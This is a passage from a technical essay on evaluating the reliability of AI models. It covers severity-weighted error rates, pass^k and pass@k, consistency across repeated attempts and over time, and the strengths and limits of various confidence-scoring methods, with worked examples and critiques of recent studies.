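| Total with weights 1, 8, 24 | 348 | 206 |

X makes a third fewer errors than Y and is still better when a severe error counts three times as much as a mild one, but Y is clearly better with NOHARM's weights. If a mild error has weight 1, a moderate one $m$ and a severe one $s$, Y is better whenever $3m + 7s > 50$.

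Wu and colleagues chose the weights 1, 8 and 24 by testing a grid of possible weights, finding a region in which small changes hardly affected the ranking of the models, and taking the lowest weights there. This stability is an advantage, but they did not derive the weights from evidence about patients, so the weights don't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A patient or a hospital might put the ratio much higher.

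Kim, Chng and colleagues (2026), in *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care*, chose weights of 1, 2 and 3 for a test in which models look at images of battlefield first aid. Their *risk-weighted hallucination rate* is

$$\text{RWHR} = \frac{\sum_i a_i\, w_i\, h_i}{\sum_i a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the model answers question $i$ and 0 if it declines, $h_i$ is 1 if the answer is wrong, and $w_i$ is the weight. The rate can exceed 1, because it is the average weight of error per answer. Qwen2-VL-7B was the best of five models at recognising treatments, with 85% correct, and had the worst risk-weighted rate, 0.92. InternVL3-38B recognised 74% and had the best rate, 0.42. Much of this difference has nothing to do with severity. The test includes questions that the images can't answer, and Qwen2-VL-7B declined only 26% of those, against 93% for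 InternVL3-38B.

The weights in this formula belong to the topic of the question. Mistaking a tourniquet for something else has weight 3 whatever the model says instead, while a mistake about paperwork has weight 1. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, keep the two kinds of severity apart, again for models that take images as well as text. A judge gives each claim a severity $s(c)$ from 0 to 1, and the average over an answer's claims is the answer's score $M(x)$. Each question $x$ also has a risk level $r_x$ from 1 to 5, and the overall score is

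$$M_{\text{risk}} = \frac{\sum_x r_x\, M(x)}{\sum_x r_x}.$$

Because the weights also appear in the denominator, this score stays between 0 and 1. But it measures only relative risk, so a test of only trivial questions and a test of only dangerous ones would produce the same score if the answers had the same errors.

Experts do not always agree on such weights. When two physicians rated the severity of errors for Kim and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.27 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Their average ratings still rose with the weights the team had set beforehand, from 1.0 for topics with weight 1 to 2.05 for weight 2 and 2.4 for weight 3. This supports the order of the weights more than the distances between them, though only seven of the 88 items had weight 1.

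A publisher can report the number of errors at each level of severity, as Wang does in the table of expected errors, and let readers decide how much weight to give each level. A museum and a poison hotline could then weight the same counts differently and reasonably choose different models.

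## How often the same question gets a right answer

A chatbot can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, because it usually picks tokens partly at random. Its *repeatability* on a question is the probability $p$ that an attempt gives a right answer. Accuracy is the average of $p$ over all the questions in a test, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot fails occasionally on every question or every time on a few.

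Suppose system A is always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the rest, while system B is right 90% of the time on every question. Both have an accuracy of 90%, and someone who asks one random question once has no reason to prefer either. But if that person asks the question eight times, all eight answers are right with probability 0.90 for A and $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ for B. Checking an answer is also more useful with A, because it shows whether later answers to the same question will be right, whereas B can be right once and wrong the next time.

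The probability that $k$ attempts are all right is called *pass^k*. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An older metric, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. It suits tasks such as programming, where automated tests can often pick out the attempt that works. If a test has $T$ questions, $p_t$ is the repeatability on question $t$, and the attempts are independent, then

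$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-p_t)^k.$$

For A, both are 0.90 whatever $k$ is. For B, pass^8 is 0.43 and pass@8 is almost exactly 1. These two systems are the extremes. With accuracy $a$, pass^k can't be lower than $a^k$ or higher than $a$. A system's place between them depends on where its variation comes from:

$$a(1-a) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(p_t)}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}_{\text{between attempts}}.$$

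The left side is 0.09 for both systems. All of it is variation between questions for A and between attempts for B. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) suggests a related analysis to check whether an agent that seems better overall is better only on particular tasks.

### Estimating pass^k from a few attempts

Nobody knows $p_t$ exactly. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a question were right, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only right ones:

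$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With five right answers in six attempts and $k = 4$, there are 15 possible groups of four attempts, and 5 of them contain only right answers, so the estimate is 0.33. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 0.48, but this shortcut is too high on average. The formula that counts groups is correct on average.

The formula needs at least $k$ attempts, so six attempts aren't enough to estimate pass^8 without further assumptions. The estimate is also very rough for a single question. System B gets all six attempts right 53% of the time, and its estimated pass^4 on that question is then 1. Even after six successes, a failure rate as high as 39% is within the 95% confidence limit. The estimate becomes useful when researchers average it over hundreds of questions.

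### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of 544 simple prompts, used this method. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another is to name the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Eighteen models tried every prompt six times without tools, and an automatic judge compared their answers with reference answers.

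| | One attempt right | pass^4 | pass^4 if all prompts were equally hard | All 16 attempts in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 69.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 22.3% | 18.6% |

The fourth column is the first percentage raised to the fourth power, which is what a system like B would score. All four models are closer to A. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 is 97.9%, only 0.4 points above its pass^4, so it gets about 2% of the prompts wrong nearly every time and almost always answers the others correctly.

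This makes one of the paper's conclusions doubtful. Kelly and colleagues write that leading models "rarely fail elementary tasks from a lack of underlying capability", because the top models get at least one attempt right in practically every family. But one success in 16 attempts at four prompts doesn't show that a model can solve the prompts it fails. Kelly and colleagues estimate that, averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in the last column comes from prompts that a model got wrong six times out of six. The share appears to be much larger for GPT-6.2 Astra.

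The last column also makes the models look less reliable than they are, because it requires all 16 attempts to be right. A model that was right 99% of the time, independently on each attempt, would score only 85%. The human comparison is weak too. Four people each tried every original prompt once and got 90.8% right, which is below the single-attempt accuracy of 12 of the 18 models. Someone with that accuracy whose errors were independent would get all 16 attempts right about 21% of the time. The researchers did not give people repeated attempts, so there is no human score to compare with 92.4%.

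The results also cover only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so they are not failure rates for everyday questions. Refusals count as failures. If refusals and cut-off answers counted as right, Claude Opus 5.5 would score 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

More reasoning before answering mostly reduced the variation between attempts. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its pass@4 from 95.6% to 97.0% and its pass^4 from 84.4% to 93.8%. The share of families with 16 right answers rose from 55% to 98% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% for vision tasks, because thinking longer does little to help a model that has misread a picture.

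### Consistent answers that are wrong

*Consistency* means giving the same answer again, right or wrong. If $q_a$ is the probability that an attempt produces answer $a$, two independent attempts agree with probability

$$\text{agreement} = \sum_a q_a^2.$$

Developers can compute agreement among samples without verifying any answers, so they also use it as a confidence score. But agreement can be high when repeatability is low. A system that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has an agreement of 1 and a repeatability of 0. High repeatability does guarantee high agreement, since if a system is right 90% of the time, two of its answers match at least 81% of the time.

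A wrong answer can be the most probable one because its cause is present in every attempt. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. Developers can make a system more consistent by lowering its *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it selects tokens. At zero, it selects the most probable token at each step. If that leads to a wrong answer such as Sydney, lowering the temperature produces that answer more often.

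Taking the most common of several answers has the same limit. The majority of five attempts is right 99% of the time with system B, but still only 90% of the time with system A. If a system answers a question correctly with probability 0.4 and gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.6, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. Asking a different model may not help either. On one spatial puzzle in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

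### Measuring the reliability of agents

Agents can vary in what they do as well as in whether they succeed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its results) and safety. The consistency metrics compare the actions an agent takes, their order, and the time and money it uses. Another, *outcome consistency*, compares only success and failure:

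$$\text{outcome consistency} = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t} \hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t),$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Over many runs, system A scores 1 and system B scores 0.64. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, because the researchers want to measure reliability separately from capability.

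The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which earlier work had found errors. Outcome consistency was low for all models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over the period, although accuracy rose considerably. Runs differed even with the temperature set to zero, which the researchers attributed to causes such as rounding differences and changing server loads.

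The formula makes the consistency part of this finding hard to interpret. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score drops from 1 to 0. If it then improves to 90%, it scores 0.64, still less than when it always failed. Newer models could therefore have far better repeatability without better outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. For outcome consistency, another possible explanation is that small models fail the same hard tasks every time. Pass^k avoids this problem because it gives no credit for repeated failure.

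Using only five runs per task also makes agents look more consistent than they are. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, its expected consistency score over $K$ runs is $1 - 4p(1-p)(1 - 1/K)$. With five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

### Changing the wording

*Robustness* to rewording is whether a system still succeeds when the same request is worded differently. Rabanser and colleagues had a model write five paraphrases of each task, then divided the accuracy on the paraphrases by the accuracy on the original wording, capping the ratio at 1. Most agents handled simulated tool failures and changed data formats well, but many did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) keeps these three kinds of robustness and adds resistance to deliberate attacks.

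A ratio of two average success rates can hide changes on individual tasks. An agent that solves half of the tasks in the original wording and only the other half in the new wording gets a perfect score, although its result changed on every task. Comparing success rates task by task would reveal this.

Rewording can also show whether a model relies on having seen a test question before. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that surface changes to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 points on average. The drop was 19.8 points in law and in ethics. The variants in Humanity's First Exam are a broader test, since some also change the right answer. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families of variants with any failure had failures on only one prompt. A right answer to one version of a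 question is therefore weak evidence about a close variant, even if the model repeatedly answers the original correctly.

### Questions whose answers change

Attempts made within minutes test the same system in the same conditions, but users return over weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is the first report of its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark. Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, from Disrupts, reports that they tested five models. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

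The staff annotated the repeated answers by hand on five criteria:

- factuality, including whether the answer represents the evidence correctly
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness
- consistency, over time and across different wordings
- civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation

Full Fact found that the chatbots were reliable and accurate on many questions, and none repeated the central misinformation behind some of the more sensitive topics. Several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated information as current. There were also a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. With only 22 questions, the test is better for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating how common they are.

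Consistency over time is desirable only while the right answer stays the same. If a benefit rate changes in week five, a chatbot that repeats the old figure for all ten weeks is consistent but wrong after the change. Repeatability can also vary when a company updates its model or when the web pages a chatbot searches change. The formula for pass^k assumes a fixed $p$, so it does not describe ten weeks of answers from a changing system.

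A single correct retest shows little about how reliable a system is, because a system that is wrong half the time would pass one retest half the time. After Full Fact (2026) published the results of an earlier trial in August, Google replied that a retest on its website gave correct answers. But Full Fact had tested the models through an interface for developers, where they may behave differently from the versions in consumer apps.

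### The cost of checking repeated answers

Every extra attempt is another answer to verify. Asking five chatbots 22 questions once a day for 70 days produces 7,700 answers, or 38,500 verdicts if someone grades each answer on five criteria. Humanity's First Exam used an automatic judge for its 58,752 answers, which would take a person about 980 hours to check at one minute each.

Grouping identical answers reduces the work, because a person needs to check each distinct answer only once. The expected number of distinct answers in $n$ attempts is

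$$\sum_a \left[1-(1-q_a)^n\right].$$

If a system answers a question correctly with probability 0.9 and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, six attempts produce an average of 1.47 distinct answers. Judging each distinct answer once, a hundred such questions require about 147 verdicts instead of 600. The reduction is largest for systems that answer consistently, whether they are right or wrong. System A needs only one verdict per question if its wrong answers never vary.

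Long answers are rarely identical word for word, so they have to be grouped by meaning, or split into claims that are then grouped. This is riskier than grouping identical answers. If a model puts "5 mg a day" and "5 mg twice a day" in the same group, a person who approves the safe dose also approves the other one. Kelly and colleagues took a similar shortcut when they studied why models failed. An automatic judge read only one wrong answer for each combination of model and prompt, which meant reading 1,492 answers instead of 5,552. They acknowledge that this assumes the other wrong answers for each combination failed for the same reason.

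Grouping also applies a checker's mistake to every answer in the group. If a person wrongly approves an answer that appeared in all six attempts, the system gets a perfect pass^4 on a question it never answered correctly. It therefore makes sense to use some of the saved time to check the largest groups twice.

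## Confidence scores produced before anyone checks

People can't check every answer, so developers look for confidence scores they can compute before anyone checks. They can derive a score from the model's token probabilities, ask the model how sure it is, compare several of its answers to the same question, or train a second program on past verdicts about answers. Most tests of these scores report two measures. *Calibration error* is the average gap between the scores and the share of answers that prove right. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

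To see how the methods differ, suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Canberra". The numbers in this example are hypothetical.

### Token probabilities

The cheapest score uses probabilities that the model computes anyway. If an answer has $L$ tokens, and $p_j$ is the probability of the $j$-th token given the question and the tokens before it, two common scores are

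$$\text{product} = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j, \qquad \text{average} = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\Big)^{1/L}.$$

Suppose the model builds "Canberra" from two tokens, "Can" with probability 0.70 and "berra" with probability 0.99. The product is 0.69 and the average, a geometric mean, is 0.83. If the model instead writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the five extra tokens might have a joint probability of 0.5, because it could have started the sentence in other ways. The product then falls to 0.35 and the average rises to 0.86, although "Can", the token that determines whether the answer is true, still has a probability of 0.70. The product falls as extra words are added, while the average can stay high despite one doubtful token if the others are easy to predict.

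The choice between the average and the product can matter a great deal. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested five small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, taking the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the average had an AUROC of 0.555 and the product had an AUROC of 0.753. The comparison is slightly rough because the two scores sometimes select different options.

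Many companies don't release token probabilities. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, could not get them for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Token probabilities are also hard to use with models that reason at length before answering. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such a model has no well-defined answer probability until it commits to an answer, and that the probability is no longer informative once the answer is written down. The researchers cut off the reasoning of Gemini 3 Flash at 90% of its length and measured the probability there. Accuracy at that point did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full reasoning, but they tried this only on simple visual tasks.

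### Confidence in the model's own words

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The model might write "95%" when asked how sure it is of "Canberra". This works with any chatbot, but the model produces the number the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that the number reflects how likely the answer is to be correct.

The confidence that recent large models report in their own answers can track correctness well. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to answer 100 trivia questions from TriviaQA and to give a confidence score with each answer. The AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. These figures are imprecise because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet only eight.

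Those error counts come from an audit. A program had compared the answers with TriviaQA's reference answers and marked 14 of DeepSeek's and 12 of Sonnet's as wrong. The researchers read each of these and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. One reference answer listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who won eight. The researchers also dropped a question about the origin of French fries because the answer is disputed. Accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Sonnet.

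Such mistakes matter more in research on confidence than in most tests, because a right answer given with high confidence but marked wrong looks exactly like overconfidence. However, the researchers did not check the answers marked right, so their audit could only raise the models' measured accuracy.

Results are worse on harder questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some whose answers nobody could know. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence score and the verdict (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. Several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random with calibrated confidence.

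Small models do even worse. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that slightly different prompts produced scores that barely correlated. The stated scores also clustered near the models' overall accuracy, which made their calibration error look good even though they did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which answers to check. Ermilova and colleagues found no strong correlation between self-assessment and correctness in four small models that answered medical questions, though they could extract usable self-assessments from only 32% to 59% of the responses.

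In longer answers, the model can attach a confidence score to each claim. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people. An automatic judge marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers overruled it on 15 of them. The final verdicts were 83 supported, five contradicted and 12 undecided. Average confidence was 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones. The gap is modest, and five contradicted claims are too few to measure it well.

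### The probability of "True"

Another method shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. The developer ignores the reply itself and reads the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}} + p_{\text{False}}}.$$

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.15, with the rest going to other tokens, P(True) for "Canberra" is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. Kadavath and colleagues proposed this score in 2022. Unlike the answer's token probabilities, it doesn't depend directly on how many ways the answer can be phrased. But it relies on the model being able to recognise errors it has just made.

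Phalod's results suggest that this depends on the kind of error. On the science questions, P(True) raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.886, well above either token score. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it reached only 0.667, compared with 0.742 for the product of token probabilities. For TinyLlama, the smallest model, it was 0.363, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. A model that picks an answer because of a misconception may well endorse it for the same reason. Phalod offers a similar interpretation, but the two tests also differ in other ways.

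When a company hides the probabilities, researchers sometimes ask the model to write P(True) as a number, which makes it a second form of stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues did this and found that DeepSeek's scores averaged 0.776, far below its accuracy of 90.9%, but still ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.920. Sonnet's scores had an AUROC of 0.959, slightly better than the confidence it had stated with its answers.

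The researchers then kept the answers fixed and changed only the question used to score them, either by paraphrasing it or by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. If a company had released only answers scoring at least 0.8, the new wording would have changed its decision on 4% to 9% of the answers.

### Agreement among samples

The previous methods need only one answer. A developer can instead ask the same question several more times and count how often the model gives the same answer. If it answers "Canberra" in seven of ten further attempts, "Sydney" in two and "Melbourne" in one, the support for "Canberra" is 0.7.

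*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how widely the answers spread. It first groups them by meaning. If $q_c$ is the share of samples with meaning $c$, its simplest version is

$$H = -\sum_c q_c \ln q_c.$$

For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten attempts agreed. Grouping matters because the seven right answers may be worded differently. If four were "Canberra", two were "It's Canberra" and one was a longer sentence, counting each wording separately would give 1.47 and make the model look less certain than it is.

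Entropy describes the spread of answers to the question, so it is the same whether the user sees "Canberra" or "Sydney". Ermilova and colleagues therefore treat uncertainty as a property of the question and confidence as a property of a particular answer. Support is 0.7 for one answer and 0.2 for the other.

Both scores fail when a model repeats the same mistake. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers per question, and all three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. The AUROC of support was only 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, far below that of stated confidence. DeepSeek's AUROC could not have exceeded $(5 + 4 \times 0.5)/9 \approx 0.78$, because four of its errors had the highest possible score and could at best tie with the right answers. Averaging support with stated confidence brought no reliable improvement.

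Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their small models. Agreement had a worse calibration error than stated confidence but was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two studies suggest that stated confidence is more useful in strong models, though the studies also used different questions. Ghosh and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict disagreement from the model's internal state before it wrote an answer. If such predictions are good enough, developers could avoid repeated sampling.

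*TrustScore* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early variant, tests whether a model sticks to its answer when offered alternatives. The model chooses between its original answer, three false alternatives and "none of the above". If the original answer is "Canberra", the alternatives might be Perth, Hobart and Darwin. The test repeats with new alternatives up to a fixed number of times. The score is 1 if the model always picks its original answer, and 0 as soon as it picks anything else.

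People marked 3,000 answers to 1,000 questions as correct or incorrect. The score's correlation with these verdicts was 0.13 for LLaMA-7B, 0.31 for FLAN-T5 and 0.35 for GPT-3.5. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variance in the verdicts, although Zheng and colleagues describe their correlations with human judgments as strong. A version that also compared answers with retrieved evidence reached 0.48 to 0.61. The evidence check alone reached 0.45 to 0.59, so the consistency test added very little.

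### Predictors trained on past verdicts

A developer who has verdicts on earlier answers can train a model to predict the verdicts on new answers. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on eight models' answers to questions from the MMLU exam. An automatic judge with access to the reference answers supplied the verdicts. The predictor takes a question and an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right.

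| Model that gave the answers | P(True): AUROC | P(True): calibration error | Predictor: AUROC | Predictor: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.584 | 0.200 | 0.849 | 0.025 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.042 | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.074 | 0.877 | 0.029 |

The predictor was not trained on answers from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B. Its lead in ranking answers is large for the two older models but almost disappears for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. It may therefore offer little advantage in ranking answers from the best current models.

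Xiao and colleagues also tested whether a model has special knowledge of its own errors. They trained Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which of their own and each other's answers were correct. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's results better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the answers. When the models saw only the questions, they did about equally well. This undermines one reason for asking a model about its own answer. Another model that knows the subject better may be a better choice for finding errors.

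Trained predictors depend on new questions resembling their training questions. When the researchers applied the MMLU predictor to TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself, but its calibration error was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Adjusting the scores (*recalibration*) using verdicts on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

### Cleanlab's combined scores

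Several scores can also be combined without any training on verdicts. An early example is BSDetector, from Chen and Mueller's *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (2023). Generating five answers and keeping the one with the highest score raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 47% to 69% on school maths problems, but only from 73.5% to 76% on TriviaQA. This method took about ten times as much computation. The baseline was a single answer, so a simple majority vote might have achieved part of the gain.

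Mueller now works at Cleanlab, where he and Goh developed CONSTRUCT, a method for scoring forms that a language model has filled in, for example with the vendor, date and total from an invoice. Cleanlab's customers in finance and insurance use it, so the company has a commercial interest in the results.

CONSTRUCT sends the completed form to a checking model five times with different instructions. One request asks for an overall score, two ask for a score for every field, and two ask for a list of suspect fields followed by an overall score. Suspect fields count as 0.1 and the others as 0.9. A field's final score is the plain average of its scores from the last four requests. For the whole form, the method first turns each set of direct field scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ into one number with a harmonic mean,

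$$S = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/S_i},$$

and then averages the two results with the three overall scores.

The harmonic mean weights the lowest score heavily. If three fields score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.17, whereas the ordinary average is 0.73. This is sensible when one wrong field makes the whole form unusable. But ten fields that each score 0.95 still have a harmonic mean of 0.95, although the chance that all ten are right would be only 60% if errors were independent. The harmonic mean is therefore more useful for deciding which forms to check first than as the probability that a form is correct. Goh and Mueller say they aim to detect errors, not to produce calibrated scores.

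The tests of CONSTRUCT used forms from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-4.1-mini as the checking model. CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC on all four data sets. Cleanlab wrote two of these sets and corrected the other two, after finding many errors in the reference answers of public data sets.

The comparison favours CONSTRUCT in one respect, because its instructions cover only correctness, while the automatic judge used as a baseline was also told to consider helpfulness, depth and creativity. A judge told to consider only correctness would have been a fairer baseline, and a test by someone outside the company would be more convincing.

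### Typicality relative to an expert model

Ermilova and colleagues score a model, the *student*, by combining token statistics with a comparison to a larger model, the *expert*. The expert supplies one answer to each training question. The researchers label a student token "correct" only if the expert's answer has the same token in the same position. If the student's answer is longer, they label all the extra tokens incorrect.

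A program called a calibrator then learns which of the student's internal states go with tokens that match the expert's. When the student answers a new question, the calibrator scores each token from the student's internal state, without consulting the expert. The score is meant to show how typical the token is of what the expert would write.

The Australian question shows how far this can be from correctness. Suppose the student writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the expert writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia". Both sentences are true, but none of their tokens match by position. If the expert had used the student's word order, a student that wrote "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would have matched the first five tokens. Training on thousands of answers may average out some of these accidents of wording, but it adds no information about which city is the capital.

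The calibrator also covers only tokens that occur at least 1,000 times in the training data. For MedGemma, one of the medical student models, 851 of 38,926 distinct tokens met that threshold. These common tokens typically make up 70% to 80% of an answer, but rare medical terms are the most likely to go without a score.

To score a whole answer, the researchers compute 15 indicators. Nine are the mean, geometric mean and standard deviation of three quantities: the calibrator's scores, the probability of the most likely token at each step, and the entropy of the token probabilities. Four more summarise the calibrator's scores and the token probabilities in other ways, and two measure how the calibrator's scores correlate with entropy. A small classifier turns the indicators into a probability that the answer is right. To train it, the researchers need verdicts on whole answers, which they obtained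 differently in each domain:

| Domain | Student | Expert | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs in BF, a language with eight commands | A purpose-built model | Stored programs with known outputs | Running the program |
| Maths problems | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B or DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Medical multiple-choice questions | MedGemma and three Qwen models | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-4.7 |

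Only the programs were directly tested for correctness. In maths, Qwen2.5-32B compared the student's steps with the expert's and passed 6,453 of 6,845 solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2 looked for the first wrong step and passed 3,452 of the same solutions. The two judges' verdicts therefore differ on at least 3,001 solutions, or 44%. The researchers consider DeepSeek-V3.2 more reliable because Qwen2.5-32B passed almost everything. This is a reasonable guess, but they had no human verdicts to test it against. They used DeepSeek-V3.2's procedure for medicine too.

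The programs show that a correct answer can be unusual. Of the 3,818 that worked, 1,490 differed from the stored program but produced the same output. The calibrator's scores for these were concentrated near zero, much more than its scores for programs identical to the stored ones.

Adding the calibrator's indicators to the eight traditional ones raised balanced accuracy by only 0.002 to 0.007 in maths and medicine. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that the classifier identifies, and 0.5 is chance. Even these small gains may be partly luck, because the researchers reported the best result from all possible combinations of indicators, and 15 indicators allow 32,767 combinations while eight allow only 255. With a simpler classifier and no such search, MedGemma's score was 0.729 with the eight traditional indicators and 0.727 with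 all 15.

For programs, one comparison shows a rise from 0.62 to 0.83, but another on the same task shows a rise of only 0.014, from 0.795 to 0.809. The researchers also moved classifiers between models and domains. In these tests, replacing one traditional indicator with a calibrator indicator improved the AUROC in 25 of 49 cases, about as often as expected by chance.

Ermilova and colleagues say that the expert is not an oracle and that their scores do not guarantee factual correctness. A stronger model is right more often, so resemblance to its text may be some evidence that an answer is right. But it cannot replace human verification, which the medical experiment did not include. One language model wrote the answers, another supplied the text for comparison, and a third judged whether the answers were correct. If all three had learned the same outdated dose, an answer giving that dose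 could look typical, be judged correct, and train the classifier to treat similar answers as reliable.

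## Comparing confidence scores with verdicts

Suppose a system attaches a confidence score to each of 100 answers, and people then judge each answer right or wrong. The system gave 60 answers a score of 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It gave the other 40 a score of 0.6, and 20 of those (50%) are right. The scores are too high in both groups, so calibration is poor. But answers with the higher score are right more often, so the scores have some discrimination. Different metrics measure these two properties. All of them are calculated as if the verdicts were correct, so checkers' mistakes distort the results.

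### Calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a system perfectly calibrated if, for every score $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{score} = p) = p.$$

Testing this for every $p$ would take infinitely many answers, so researchers group answers with similar scores into *bins*. A *reliability diagram* plots the share of answers in each bin that are correct against the bin's average score. For a perfectly calibrated system, all points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the points are at (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.5), both below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many answers are in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

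*Expected calibration error* (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. If bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, with average score $\bar c_b$ and share right $\bar z_b$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar z_b - \bar c_b| = 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.10.$$

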